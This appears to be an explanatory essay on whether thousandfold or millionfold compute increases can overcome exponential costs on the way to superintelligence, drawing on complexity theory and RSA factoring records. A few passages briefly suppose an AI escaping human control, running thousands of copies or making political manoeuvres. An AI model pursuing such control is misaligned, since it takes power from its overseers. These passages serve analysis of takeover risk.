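# Can Thousands or Millions of Times More Compute Overcome Exponential Costs on the Way to Greater Intelligence?

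## The dispute and the terms it needs

Many of the problems an intelligent agent has to solve require steeply more computation as they get larger. Some writers conclude that superintelligence, meaning artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than any human, is unlikely. They argue that a computer thousands or millions of times more powerful would solve only slightly harder problems, and so would be only slightly more intelligent. Their critics answer that engineers can multiply computing power by factors of that size, and that even a modest lead over human ability could have very large effects. The dispute is about how much ability a very large increase in computing power would add, and how much ability it would take to matter.

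The work needed to open a combination lock by trying every combination grows exponentially with the number of digits. A three-digit lock has 1,000 combinations, a four-digit lock has 10,000, and each further digit multiplies the number by ten. Suppose a machine can try every combination of a ten-digit lock in one day. In the same time, a machine a thousand times faster can get through thirteen digits, and one a million times faster can get through sixteen. Both are useless against a forty-digit lock. But a twelve-digit lock would take the original machine a hundred days and the thousandfold faster machine less than two and a half hours.

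### Measures of cost

Compute is the number of basic arithmetic operations a computer performs for a task, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Ten doublings of compute multiply it by 1,024, and twenty multiply it by about a million. An order of magnitude is a tenfold increase, or about 3.3 doublings. Trying every code on a combination lock takes one more order of magnitude of compute for each extra digit.

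Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size. It usually studies asymptotic cost, which is how those resources grow as the size increases without limit, ignoring fixed multipliers. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) illustrates the main kinds with arithmetic. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the schoolroom method takes about n² steps, so doubling the number of digits quadruples the work. That cost is polynomial because it grows like a fixed power of the size. The lock's cost, 10ⁿ, is exponential because each unit added to the size multiplies the work by a constant factor. A super-polynomial cost outgrows every fixed power. This category includes exponential costs and milder cases, such as finding the prime factors of an n-digit number, for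 which the fastest known method takes very roughly 2^(∛n) steps.

Theorists call polynomial methods efficient and exponential ones inefficient. Aaronson acknowledges that an exponential method taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would in practice be far faster than a polynomial method taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps. Logically, a statement about growth towards infinity need not imply anything about a problem of size 10,000. The labels have survived because they have so often matched practical experience, so they are good evidence of difficulty, but not proof.

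Asymptotic analysis also leaves out the constant factor, the fixed multiplier on running time that comes from hardware and implementation. One machine can be a million times faster than another even though running time grows at the same exponential rate on both.

Three more terms describe AI developers' compute. Training compute is used once to produce a model, while inference compute is used each time the model runs, including for longer reasoning and repeated attempts at the same task. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the factor by which better algorithms reduce the compute needed, relative to a fixed earlier method. If a new algorithm needs a quarter as many operations as the old one, each operation counts as four, so effective compute doubles twice with no additional chips. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a post on the forum LessWrong, measures the level of software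 in a unit of this kind, "2020-FLOP per FLOP".

### The sceptical argument

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* (2014), the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam argued against a "hard takeoff", in which an AI rapidly redesigns itself into something godlike. He said that most interesting real-world problems do not scale linearly. His example was chemistry, where researchers have trillions of times more computing power per dollar than they had in the 1950s but still cannot model more than a few electrons exactly. If designing a mind is a similar problem, each improvement will be harder than the last, and in Naam's calculations, self-improvement levelled off.

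Walsh (2016) also drew on complexity theory in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. He wrote that even exponential improvements in computers are "no match for computational complexity", because the computation some algorithms need grows even faster, and no computer, however powerful, can solve certain problems. He acknowledged that much of the theory concerns worst cases, which AI researchers routinely get around with heuristics (rules of thumb that usually work), but he thought there are limits to how good heuristics can be.

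The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, rebuilt the argument as a chain of eight steps. It relies on the class NP, which contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, even if finding a solution is hard; a Sudoku is the familiar example. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as anything in NP. Nobody has proved that they need more than polynomial time, but nearly all theorists assume it. In paraphrase, the steps are these:

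1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are in hard complexity classes such as NP or NP-hard. Examples are planning the shortest route through many cities, proving theorems, training neural networks and playing Go.
2. An agent can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger problems than other agents do.
4. Handling a somewhat bigger problem earns an agent only a little more in the real world.
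5. Earning a little more makes little difference in the long run.
6. An AI that became the best agent would therefore have only small long-term consequences.
7. If each AI has only small consequences, all AIs together have small consequences.
8. AI will therefore have only small long-term consequences.

Steps 1 to 3 contain all the claims about computation. Steps 4 and 5 are claims about the world, and complexity theory has no bearing on them. For example, a theorem about how the computation needed for route planning grows does not determine what a slightly shorter route is worth to a shipping company. Step 7 is a further claim about consequences, not just a summary, because many small effects can add up to a large one. In an early reply to Naam, William Hertling gave the example of chess. There are perhaps hundreds or low thousands of very strong human players, whereas the best chess program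 can run on millions of machines at once.

Gwern regards each of the first five steps as questionable or false. He objects to step 1 because agents can usually settle for approximate answers or for good performance in typical cases. He objects to step 3 because humans and AIs can face the same asymptotic cost and still perform very differently due to constant factors. Against steps 4 and 5, he argues that small advantages accumulate and often decide competitions.

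The conclusion in step 8 goes further than Naam or Walsh did. Naam expected the arrival of digital minds to be "a big deal" and denied only that they would keep improving themselves at an ever faster pace. Walsh predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years and doubted only the runaway growth. Refuting step 8 therefore doesn't refute their narrower claim. A recent essay in the newsletter Noahpinion is closer to steps 4 and 5. It argues that something deserving the name of superintelligence has already arrived and yet "the world remains much the same". That observation doesn't rely on complexity theory, and it is weak evidence about long-term consequences because it covers only the short time since such systems appeared.

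### The reply on resources

Gwern's answer to the computational steps is that an agent facing a steep increase in required computation can use more compute, even without cleverer algorithms. Gwern reads Naam's model as holding the supply of compute fixed, which would suit an AI permanently confined to one computer but not one that could acquire more machines. Large technology companies already control millions of processor cores, and nobody has yet reached a limit on how much computation people can do on Earth or in space. Gwern concludes that increases of "thousands or millions of times", together with longer timescales, can "overcome the asymptotic to achieve the next intelligence increase". The passage ends with the remark that a human-level AI might "only" manage "a few dozen doublings".

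"Overcome" here has to mean having enough compute to keep improving despite the exponential scaling. A machine with a thousand times more compute still needs ten times the work for each additional digit, and Gwern grants that the scaling will "kick in at some point". If compute is added in equal amounts, each addition yields a smaller improvement than the last, and the improvements may converge on a ceiling. The same curve can also be described as a rise in the compute needed for each further improvement, and an agent that can supply that compute keeps improving. Naam's calculations bear on the separate question of whether the improvements themselves help the agent obtain it.

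Some of the sceptical literature accepts that more hardware would help. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) argues that if the hard complexity classes really are hard, computers will only ever solve certain problems approximately, and better solutions will come from more hardware rather than higher intelligence.

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) raises a more direct objection about supply. It argues that if hardware and data have varying costs of search and acquisition, further improvements in them should become harder to obtain as intelligence rises, which would curtail an intelligence explosion. Both this objection and the claim it answers are conditional. Gwern doesn't estimate what resources the next increase in intelligence would require or how much compute an agent could obtain. Gwern's argument therefore shows that steep resource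 requirements are not a barrier by themselves, but not that any agent could meet them.

### A few dozen doublings of what?

The phrase "a few dozen doublings" has two possible meanings, and they are very far apart.

If the doublings are doublings of compute, a few dozen of them, taken as 24 to 36, would multiply compute by between about 17 million and 69 billion. That is equivalent to adding seven to ten digits to the lock. The opening of Gwern's sentence favours this reading, since a thousandfold to millionfold increase is ten to twenty doublings of compute. If each further increase in intelligence requires a thousand times more compute, 24 to 36 doublings would be enough for roughly two or three increases. If each requires a million times more, they would be enough for about one.

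The other reading takes them as doublings of intelligence. The text supports this too, since the sentence has just mentioned "the next intelligence increase", and Gwern later writes of the computation needed "for each doubling of intelligence", adding that the amount increases steeply. This reading makes the claim far stronger. If each doubling of intelligence required a thousand times more compute, 24 doublings would need 10⁷² times the original compute, and even more if the multiple rose with each doubling. They would need only 17 million times the compute if intelligence grew in direct proportion to compute, but then the steep increase in dispute would not exist.

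Talk of doubling intelligence also assumes a scale on which "twice as intelligent" means something. Walsh's quibble with the whole debate is that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends entirely on the scale, because exponential growth on one scale is linear growth on its logarithm. Chess's Elo ratings have the same problem. They are designed so that a player rated 100 points above another can expect to win 64% of the time, according to a 2018 post on Princeton CITP's blog. Only the differences between ratings matter, since adding the same number of points to every rating would leave all the predictions unchanged. A player rated 2,800 is therefore not twice as good as one rated 1,400 in any useful sense.

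One chart that Naam published did define intelligence, as the ability to do AI research, so an AI of intelligence 2 would do twice as much AI research as an AI of intelligence 1. This definition makes doubling meaningful, but it blurs the difference between a better AI and more copies of the same AI. If research divides neatly among workers, two copies of an AI are "twice as intelligent" as one and require only twice the compute.

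Comparisons between animals show that a doubling of resources corresponds only loosely to what observers would call a doubling of intelligence. Gwern gives counts of 71 million neurons for a house mouse, 760 million for a cat and 86 billion for a human. The cat has about eleven times as many neurons as the mouse but does not seem eleven times as intelligent. The human has 113 times as many as the cat, or just under seven doublings, and no one has quantified the difference in intelligence between them. Neurons are not units of compute, and brains differ in structure as well as size, so these figures can't be used to estimate how much compute a given gain in machine ability would require. But they suggest that a few doublings in hardware can accompany a very large difference in what a species can do.

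### Price and danger

Gwern's sentence therefore contains two questions that need separate answers. One is how many doublings of compute the next recognisable level of ability requires, and whether anyone can supply them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sees the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning what a mind gains by using computing power and better algorithms to build better minds. The range of possible returns is still wide. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* includes under AI self-improvement cases where ability explodes, where progress only speeds up by some multiple, and where the gains soon fizzle out.

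The other question is how many doublings of computing power would make a human-level AI, one about as good as skilled people at most cognitive work, a serious threat. The answer does not follow from how much compute greater intelligence requires. Chess programs became much stronger than every grandmaster without endangering anyone. Conversely, Hertling agreed with Naam that there would be no hard takeoff but still expected a future that would probably be out of human control. He imagined a first human-level AI that needs 10,000 computers. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the same AI needs about 100 computers ten years later and only one after another ten. Those thirteen or so doublings would not make the AI more intelligent, but 10,000 computers could then run ten thousand copies of it, or one copy ten thousand times faster.

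## What a thousandfold or millionfold budget buys

How much a larger computing budget helps depends on how steeply the compute a method needs rises with problem size. If a method needs C(n) compute for a problem of size n, then multiplying a budget of C(n) by M raises the largest size it can handle from n to n′, where C(n′) = M · C(n). Solving this equation for polynomial and for exponential C(n) gives two rules.

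### Multiplying the size or adding to it

A polynomial cost has the form C(n) = c · n^k, where c and k are constants. If the budget grows by a factor of M, the solvable size rises from n to n′, where c · n′^k = M · c · n^k. The c cancels, which leaves n′ = M^(1/k) · n. At a cost of n², a millionfold budget multiplies the solvable size by the square root of a million, which is 1,000.

If the compute needed to solve a problem of size n grows exponentially, it has the form C(n) = c · b^n, where b is the base. Multiplying the available compute by M raises the largest solvable size from n to n′ = n + log M / log b, because the constant c cancels again. The increase is the same however large n already was. When b = 2, a million times more compute adds about 20 to n, because 2^20 is about a million.

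| Cost of the method | Thousandfold budget | Millionfold budget | Billionfold budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | size × 1,000 | size × 1,000,000 | size × 1,000,000,000 |
| n² | size × 32 | size × 1,000 | size × 32,000 |
| n³ | size × 10 | size × 100 | size × 1,000 |
| 1.1^n | size + 72 | size + 145 | size + 217 |
| 2^n | size + 10 | size + 20 | size + 30 |
| 10^n | size + 3 | size + 6 | size + 9 |
| n!, starting from size 20 | size + 2 | size + 4 | size + 6 |

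The last row includes a starting size because neither rule covers it. A program that tries every order in which a traveller could visit n cities has n! = 1 × 2 × … × n orders to check, so each extra city multiplies the work by a larger number than the one before. Starting from 100 cities, a thousand times more compute is enough for one more city, and a million times more is enough for two.

A millionfold increase in compute lets a method handle problems 145 units larger if it takes 1.1^n steps, but only 20 units larger if it takes 2^n steps, although both are exponential. Handling problems 100 units larger takes about 14,000 times as much compute (just under 14 doublings) at 1.1^n and about 10^30 times as much (100 doublings) at 2^n. The base therefore matters as much as whether the growth is exponential. With equal constant factors, a 1.1^n method takes fewer steps than an n³ method for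 sizes from 2 to about 160.

The percentage gain in solvable size, however, does not depend on the base. With a constant factor of 1 and an initial budget of 10^12 steps, a millionfold increase raises the solvable size from about 40 to 60 if the number of steps grows as 2^n, and from about 290 to 435 if it grows as 1.1^n. Both are gains of 50%. Doubling the size squares the number of steps, so it would take 10^12 times the initial budget.

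This limits one of Gwern's arguments. Gwern writes that careful programming and specialised hardware can improve performance by several orders of magnitude, and that if this doubles the size of the input an agent can handle, or multiplies it by ten, the difference between the best and worst agents is hard to call "slight". A thousandfold improvement does multiply the size by ten when the number of steps grows as n³. When the number of steps grows exponentially, the same improvement doubles the size only of problems that the agent could already solve in about a thousand steps.

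The same arithmetic helps explain why trillions of times more computing power achieved so little in Naam's chemistry example. In the passage Gwern quotes, Naam adds that the fastest and least accurate methods require computation that grows as n². With a trillion times more computing power, those methods could handle problems a million times larger. If each added particle doubled the computation needed for an exact result, the same increase would add only 40 particles.

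### Factoring, between polynomial and exponential

The compute needed to find the prime factors of a large number falls between these two kinds, and decades of record attempts give some evidence of how it grows. RSA encryption relies on the fact that multiplying two large primes is quick but recovering them from the product is hard. Cryptographers give the length of the product in bits, or binary digits. A 768-bit number has 232 decimal digits.

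The number field sieve is the best publicly known method for large numbers without a special form. According to Kleinjung, Aoki and colleagues (2010), in *Factorization of a 768-bit RSA modulus*, its expected running time for a number N is

exp[(c + o(1)) · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3)], with c = (64/9)^(1/3) ≈ 1.92.

Here exp[x] means e raised to the power x, ln is the natural logarithm, and o(1) is a correction that shrinks towards zero as N grows. The length of the number is proportional to ln N. The computation required would grow exponentially with the length if the two powers were 1 and 0 instead of 1/3 and 2/3, and polynomially if they were 0 and 1. The formula is heuristic, meaning it relies on plausible assumptions that nobody has proved.

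Kleinjung and colleagues estimated that a 768-bit number is several thousand times harder to factor than a 512-bit one, and that a 1,024-bit number is about a thousand times harder than a 768-bit one. The formula without its correction term gives ratios of about 6,100 and 1,200. The second increase of 256 bits therefore multiplies the work by less than the first. If the work grew exponentially with the number of bits, the two ratios would be equal. That happens with a program that tries every possible divisor up to the square root of N, where each additional 256 bits multiplies the work by 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38.

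Inverting the formula gives the number of bits a given compute budget can reach. Starting from 768 bits, a thousand times more compute reaches about 1,020 bits, a million times more reaches about 1,310, and a billion times more reaches about 1,640. Each factor of a thousand adds somewhat more bits than the last (about 250, 290 and 340), but the percentage increase shrinks.

The public record has risen slowly. Kleinjung and colleagues thought in 2010 that, on an optimistic view, an academic team might factor a 1,024-bit number within a decade. By 2020 the record was 829 bits, set by factoring RSA-250, which is named for its 250 decimal digits. In September 2026 Eric Lu, of the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260, which has 862 bits. Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the RSA-250 team, expected RSA-260 to take roughly three times as much computation as RSA-250, according to Scientific American's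 *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*; the formula gives 2.6. The same month Stephen Weis, an engineer at the AI company Anthropic, reported factoring an 896-bit number, according to Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?*. By the formula, that number is about 40 times harder to factor than the 768-bit one, so the difficulty of the record has doubled little more than five times in nearly 17 years.

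This record reflects what a few small teams chose to spend, so it is poor evidence of what anyone could afford. Lu put the cost of the RSA-260 computation at about $414,000, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. By the formula, factoring a 1,024-bit number would take about 80 times as much work, or some $30 million at the same prices, which is well within a thousandfold budget.

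RSA keys now have at least 2,048 bits. The blog post *New RSA number factored* estimates that breaking a 2,048-bit key would take roughly 10^10 times the effort of factoring RSA-260, or about 33 doublings. At Lu's prices, that would cost about $4 quadrillion, dozens of times the world's annual economic output. With the same method and cost formula, a thousandfold budget is therefore decisive against a 1,024-bit key but almost useless against a 2,048-bit one.

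### Time and parallel machines

Total compute is the speed of the machines multiplied by how long they run, so running longer can substitute for adding hardware. Extending a calculation from an hour to a year multiplies its compute by almost 8,800, or about 13 doublings. Extending it from one year to ten adds only 3.3 more. Using a thousand machines instead of one, and running each a thousand times longer, increases the budget a millionfold. The RSA-250 computation used 2,700 core-years, equivalent to one processor core running for 2,700 years. The team spread it over tens of thousands of machines and finished in a few months, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020).

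More computing time is useful only if the answer is still needed when it arrives. Gwern quotes the computer scientists Lipton and Regan, who point out that calculating tomorrow's weather is pointless if it takes a week.

Extra machines have a different limitation. They can share work that divides into independent pieces, but they cannot speed up a chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, describes the effect. If a fraction s of the original running time cannot be divided, and M machines share the rest perfectly, the calculation runs

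1 / (s + (1 − s)/M)

times faster. As M grows, this approaches 1/s and never exceeds it. A task that is 10% sequential can never run more than ten times faster, however many machines work on it.

The number field sieve has parts of both kinds. Its main stage, sieving, collects numbers that factor entirely into small primes. Different machines can search different ranges without communicating. A later stage, the matrix step, finds combinations of these numbers whose products are perfect squares, which lead to the factors of N. To do this, it multiplies a huge matrix by a vector, then multiplies the matrix by the result, and so on for hundreds of thousands of steps.

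For the 768-bit number, sieving took almost ten times as much computing time as the matrix step. If sieving takes ten units of time and the matrix step takes one, a single machine needs 11 units. If we assume for simplicity that the matrix step cannot be divided among machines, a thousand machines cut the sieving to 0.01 units, so the whole calculation takes 1.01 units and runs 10.9 times faster than on one machine. A million machines run it 11 times faster than one, which shortens the wait by about 1% compared with a thousand machines.

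In practice, the matrix step could be partly split up. Kleinjung and colleagues divided it into eight sequences, which ran at the same time on clusters in France, Japan and Switzerland. A central computer cluster then had to combine the results. Using eight sequences instead of the four in an earlier record quadrupled the running time of this combining stage, which took 17 hours and 20 minutes. If the time kept quadrupling with each doubling of the number of sequences, 64 sequences would need about 46 days of combining on the same cluster. The division of work between sieving and the matrix step has hardly changed since. In Lu's computation, Root.cz reports, sieving took 3,813 days of processor time and the matrix calculations took 467, a ratio of about eight to one.

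Amdahl's law limits how soon an answer arrives but does not change the number of operations it requires. A faster processor or a longer deadline still helps with the sequential part, so a millionfold budget made up of a million slow machines can achieve much less than one made up of faster machines and more time.

### Moving along the curve and changing it

An agent can "overcome" an asymptotic limit by using more compute with the same method, or by finding a better method whose compute requirements follow a different curve. Gwern's remark about increases of "thousands or millions of times" concerns the first. If a problem of size n takes 2^n compute, an agent whose compute budget doubles every year can handle problems one unit larger each year, and each added unit takes as much compute as all the earlier ones together.

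A method whose cost grows more slowly can help far more than a larger budget. If a method takes 2^n steps to solve a problem of size n, a budget of 10^12 steps solves problems up to about size 40. A method that takes 1.1^n steps would reach about size 290 on the same budget. The 2^n method would need about 10^75 times more compute to solve problems of that size.

Factoring has already had one such change. The cost formula for the best methods before the number field sieve had powers of 1/2 and 1/2 instead of 1/3 and 2/3, and Kleinjung and colleagues note that methods of that type cannot do better. Going from 768 to 1,024 bits multiplies the work by about 1,200 with the number field sieve, compared with about 35,000 with the quadratic sieve, the leading method of the earlier type, using its usual constant of 1.

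Faster code for an existing method only lowers the constant factor, so it has the same effect as a larger budget. Lu used the number field sieve and estimates that he made sieving about ten times more efficient in practice. AI programming agents helped write and tune the code for graphics processors. According to Rzeczpospolita, Weis also used an AI model to adapt the software, but stressed that his experiment did not significantly speed up the algorithm itself. If the work grows as 2^n, a tenfold saving raises the largest feasible n by a little over three, and raising it by three more still multiplies the work by eight.

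A lower constant factor saves the same multiple at every size, whereas a better curve saves a larger multiple as size grows, so comparing savings across sizes distinguishes the two. In 2026 researchers in San Diego and Nancy described an attack that forges RSA signatures without factoring the key. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* reports that the attack takes 2^65 operations instead of 2^80 for a 1,024-bit key, and 2^90 instead of 2^112 for a 2,048-bit key. The saving grows from a factor of 2^15 to 2^22, and reaches 2^25 for a 4,096-bit key.

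The attack takes less computation partly because it solves a different problem. The attacker needs temporary access to a service that applies the private key to any number it receives, and common signature schemes do not provide such access. The practical saving was also smaller than expected from the operation counts. The researchers used about 1,380 core-years against a 1,024-bit key, compared with an estimated 500,000 to 1,000,000 for factoring it, according to Хакер's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026). That is a reduction by a factor of several hundred, whereas 15 doublings would be a factor of about 33,000. The paper had not yet passed peer review.

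AI systems have also begun to find algorithms whose computation grows more slowly with problem size. Agents at Google DeepMind found a method for factoring many keys of the same length together that requires asymptotically less computation than earlier methods. *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) reports that it reduces the computation for each additional 1,024-bit key by a factor of about 30.

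But a better curve may bring no benefit at the sizes people care about. In November 2026 Anthropic published a faster way to solve some of the mathematical problems behind newer encryption schemes. It is faster only for very large keys, and the company expects no practical effect, according to HeadTopics' *憶測呼んだアンソロピックの暗号解読成果、「現実的な影響なし」*. There were also rumours that an AI company had found a polynomial method for factoring, but no such method was made public, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) reported in December that RSA remained unbroken. *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) points out that even a proven polynomial method might not break today's keys, because its constant factor could be too large.

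The mathematician Peter Shor published a polynomial method for quantum computers in 1994, but nobody has a machine that can run it on a 2,048-bit key. Estimates of how many physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) such a machine would need have fallen from about 20 million in 2019 to under a million in 2025 and 22,593 in 2026. Chip.pl's *Szyfrowanie bankowe może paść w 90 minut?* (2026) warns that these figures rest on different assumptions and designs. The lowest comes from a non-peer-reviewed analysis by Alice & Bob, a company with a commercial interest in the result, and assumes an exceptionally low rate of one kind of error. If that error occurred once an hour in each qubit, the estimate would roughly double.

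## Whether the tasks that matter have worst-case costs

A program that finds the shortest route through a set of cities by trying every order takes factorial time, but a cleverer program may need far less work. Complexity theorists also prove results about the problems themselves, which apply to every possible method, including those nobody has invented yet. The sceptical argument starts from these results. Whether they imply that an agent's tasks take a lot of compute in practice depends on which inputs the agent meets and how good its answers need to be.

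### What a hardness result covers

The worst-case cost of a method is the most work it can take on any input of a given size. Its average-case cost is the work it takes on average, given some assumption about which inputs are likely. The two are far apart for Quicksort, a common way of sorting a list. Quicksort picks one item, splits the others into those that belong before it and those that belong after it, and does the same to each part. A list of a million items takes some 20 to 30 million comparisons when the splits are fairly even, but about 500 billion when every split leaves all the other items on one side. Gwern points out that Quicksort is still usually faster than merge sort, which has a much better worst case. The worst case becomes a danger when an adversary can choose the input, as an attacker might to overload a server.

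NP-hardness concerns worst cases. The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT problem is a list of conditions, called clauses, on variables that can each be true or false, such as "A is true or B is false or C is true". The task is to find values that satisfy every clause or show that there are none. A programmer can translate any problem in NP into SAT, including the search for a proof of limited length, so a polynomial method for SAT would solve them all in polynomial time. The usual assumption that P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems that polynomial methods can solve, implies that every method for SAT is slow on some inputs. A method may still be fast on most inputs, or on all the inputs anyone cares about.

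An approximate solution falls short of the best possible one by a limited amount. Suppose a traveller wants to fill a bag with the most valuable selection of items within a weight limit. Finding the best selection is NP-hard, but a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee one worth at least 99% as much, or 99.9%, with more computation needed for a closer guarantee.

*10 quick takes about AGI*, a LessWrong post, concludes that complexity theory has no practical bearing on what AIs or humans can do. Hardness results concern general methods for whole families of problems, and an agent facing one particular problem may be able to exploit a regularity in it, settle for an approximation or avoid the problem. But the post's conclusion is too strong as a general rule. A theorem can leave these options open without anyone being able to find one that works, so the evidence has to come from actual problems.

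### Routes, formulas and games

Researchers have solved a traveling salesman problem with 85,900 cities exactly, according to Gwern, even though the number of possible tours has more than 386,000 digits. Their software calculated a lower bound on the length of any tour and kept raising it until it met the length of the best tour found so far. This proved that the tour was the shortest without the software having to examine the tours one by one.

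Researchers can also use lower bounds to judge how good an approximate answer is when nobody knows the exact one. By 2007, they had found a world tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. A 10,000-kilometre route with that margin would be less than five kilometres too long. Removing the last fraction of a percentage point can still take enormous amounts of computation, as Gwern notes, but most users can do without that much precision.

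SAT solvers have had similar success. Gwern quotes results from the computer scientist Jussi Rintanen, who translated planning problems into SAT. His planner solved a satellite problem with 19.89 million variables and 69.99 million clauses in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation, and never had to undo a choice. For an airport traffic problem, it proved that no plan existed within 65 time steps by showing that a formula with 108 million clauses had no solution. It then found a plan within 85 steps. Rintanen described these as extreme cases, and more typical problems had fewer than two million variables.

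The satellite problem was huge but easy because the solver never had to undo a choice. A much smaller problem can be far harder. For example, a formula stating that 21 pigeons fit into 20 holes, with no more than one pigeon in each, needs only 420 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. Most SAT solvers rely on a form of reasoning called resolution, and Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the number of resolution steps needed to refute such formulas grows exponentially with the number of holes. A person can see immediately by counting that 21 pigeons do not fit. The number of variables is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, and a different way of reasoning can avoid exponential growth that no realistic amount of extra computing power could overcome.

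A program can also avoid a hardness result by specialising. Any method that sorts a list of n items purely by comparing them needs at least about n log n comparisons in the worst case. But a program that only has to sort a billion whole numbers between 0 and 100 can keep 101 counters, go through the list once, and then write out each number as many times as it occurred. This takes time proportional to n, which does not contradict the theorem because the program cannot sort arbitrary items.

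Machines surpassed humans at Go without solving the underlying problem. If the board can be arbitrarily large, working out which player can force a win is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE includes all of NP. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which defeated one of the world's best players in 2016, used neural networks to select promising moves and judge positions, so it examined only a tiny fraction of the possible continuations. Nobody knows how to play perfectly on a full-sized board, but a program can win by making fewer or smaller mistakes than its opponent.

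In a passage that Gwern quotes, Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, wrote that some mathematical problems will always be challenging or impossible for computers, so people who can push back the boundary of hard problems "need never fear for lack of work". Gwern replies that chess and Go, Myhrvold's own examples of AI success, are hard in exactly this sense. A proof that a problem is hard also applies to human mathematicians, unless human brains can do something that computers cannot. It implies that there will always be unsolved problems, but not that humans will be the ones to make progress on them.

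### Protein folding

Naam's examples of exponentially difficult problems include some important cases of protein folding. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. In simplified models that place the chain on a grid, finding the shape with the lowest energy is NP-hard. Yet in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of many natural proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements, and the company has since released predictions for roughly 200 million proteins.

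AlphaFold did not overturn the hardness result, which concerns the worst case among all possible chains. Natural proteins are a special selection, because evolution tends to eliminate chains that don't settle reliably into a useful shape. AlphaFold's developers also trained it on structures that biologists had determined in the laboratory over several decades. It compares each protein with related proteins from other species, because amino acids that tend to change together during evolution are often close to each other in the folded shape. It is less reliable for proteins with few known relatives, and some stretches of protein have no single correct shape for it to predict.

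Naam's inference that exponential difficulty means slow progress was therefore wrong for most of the proteins biologists wanted to understand. But success with these proteins required a lot of experimental data as well as computing power, and such data may not exist for other hard problems.

### Where hardness persists

Hard cases are not always rare. Cryptographers need problems without exploitable structure, because a code that was hard to break for only a few keys would be useless. Breaking it has to be hard for almost every key. Nobody has shown that this average-case hardness follows from P ≠ NP, but in practice a typical 2,048-bit RSA key still can't be broken after decades of effort.

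A complexity theorist who replied online to Gwern's essay went further and denied that breaking codes is an unusually hard problem. A cryptographer needs a problem that is hard for an attacker but easy for whoever holds the key, and this requirement excludes many of the hardest problems. The theorist thought that some practical problems were harder still, such as finding an airline's most profitable schedule, proving mathematical statements and checking that software always does what it should. Airlines work hard on heuristics that probably still miss the best schedule. The theorist nevertheless expected computers to outperform humans at these tasks, but concluded that a superintelligent AI would not be omnipotent and might be unable to predict accurately how the world would respond to its political manoeuvres.

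Approximation does not always help either. In the problem MAX-3SAT, each clause contains three conditions on different variables and is satisfied if at least one of them holds. The goal is to satisfy as many clauses as possible. If a program sets every variable by tossing a coin, all three conditions in a given clause fail with probability 1/8, so on average 7/8 of the clauses are satisfied. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that if P ≠ NP, no polynomial method can guarantee a fraction higher than 7/8 by any fixed margin, even when some assignment would satisfy every clause. Packing a bag is also NP-hard, yet efficient methods can get as close as anyone likes to the best answer. But Håstad's theorem is also about worst cases, and Rintanen's planner satisfied every clause in formulas with tens of millions of them.

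Gwern also suggests randomised algorithms, which make some choices at random and have a small chance of error. Randomness probably can't reduce the time a problem takes from exponential to polynomial. Most theorists believe that P = BPP, which means that any problem a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with a low probability of error can also be solved in polynomial time without randomness. Randomness can still save a lot of work. The usual random test for prime numbers misses a composite number at most a quarter of the time, so 20 independent runs reduce the chance of error below one in a trillion. Mathematicians found a polynomial test without randomness in 2002, but programmers still prefer the random one because it is faster.

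Keith Adams bases a general argument about AI on such limits in Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*. He argues that "intelligence" isn't defined precisely enough to support theorems, whereas hardness is, and that a hard problem resists any computational entity "no matter how smart". Engineers can use hard problems to build barriers, as they do in cryptography. Adams expects hard problems to arise often enough in ordinary settings, even where nobody has built such barriers, to limit AIs much as they limit people.

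Adams is right that intelligence alone cannot make a hard problem easy, which is a good reason to reject stories in which a superintelligent AI can compute anything it likes. But his examples of hard problems are route planning, SAT and packing a bag, all of which people often solve well enough for practical purposes. He also acknowledges that he has no exact way of turning the guarantees of cryptography into guarantees about AI. And if the same limits apply to humans and machines, they don't determine which will do better. Gwern quotes Aaronson's remark that robots could defeat humanity without solving NP problems in polynomial time, as long as their imperfect heuristics were better than ours.

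### Avoiding the hard problem

An agent can often reach its goal without solving the hard problem. A warehouse robot may be worse than a human worker at finding its way around, but its owner can put barcodes on the floor so that the robot can always determine its location. Gwern describes how the US National Security Agency, according to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, got around encryption without needing a faster way to factor numbers, by intercepting computers in the post to plant hardware in them, tapping cables between data centres and stealing keys.

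The complexity theorist accepted that such attacks work but saw a limit to them. If two people communicate using devices that can only edit and encrypt text, an attacker who cannot break the code needs physical access to one of the devices, so the defenders know what to protect. Encryption that an AI cannot break is therefore a real obstacle, although how well it protects them depends on the people and equipment around it.

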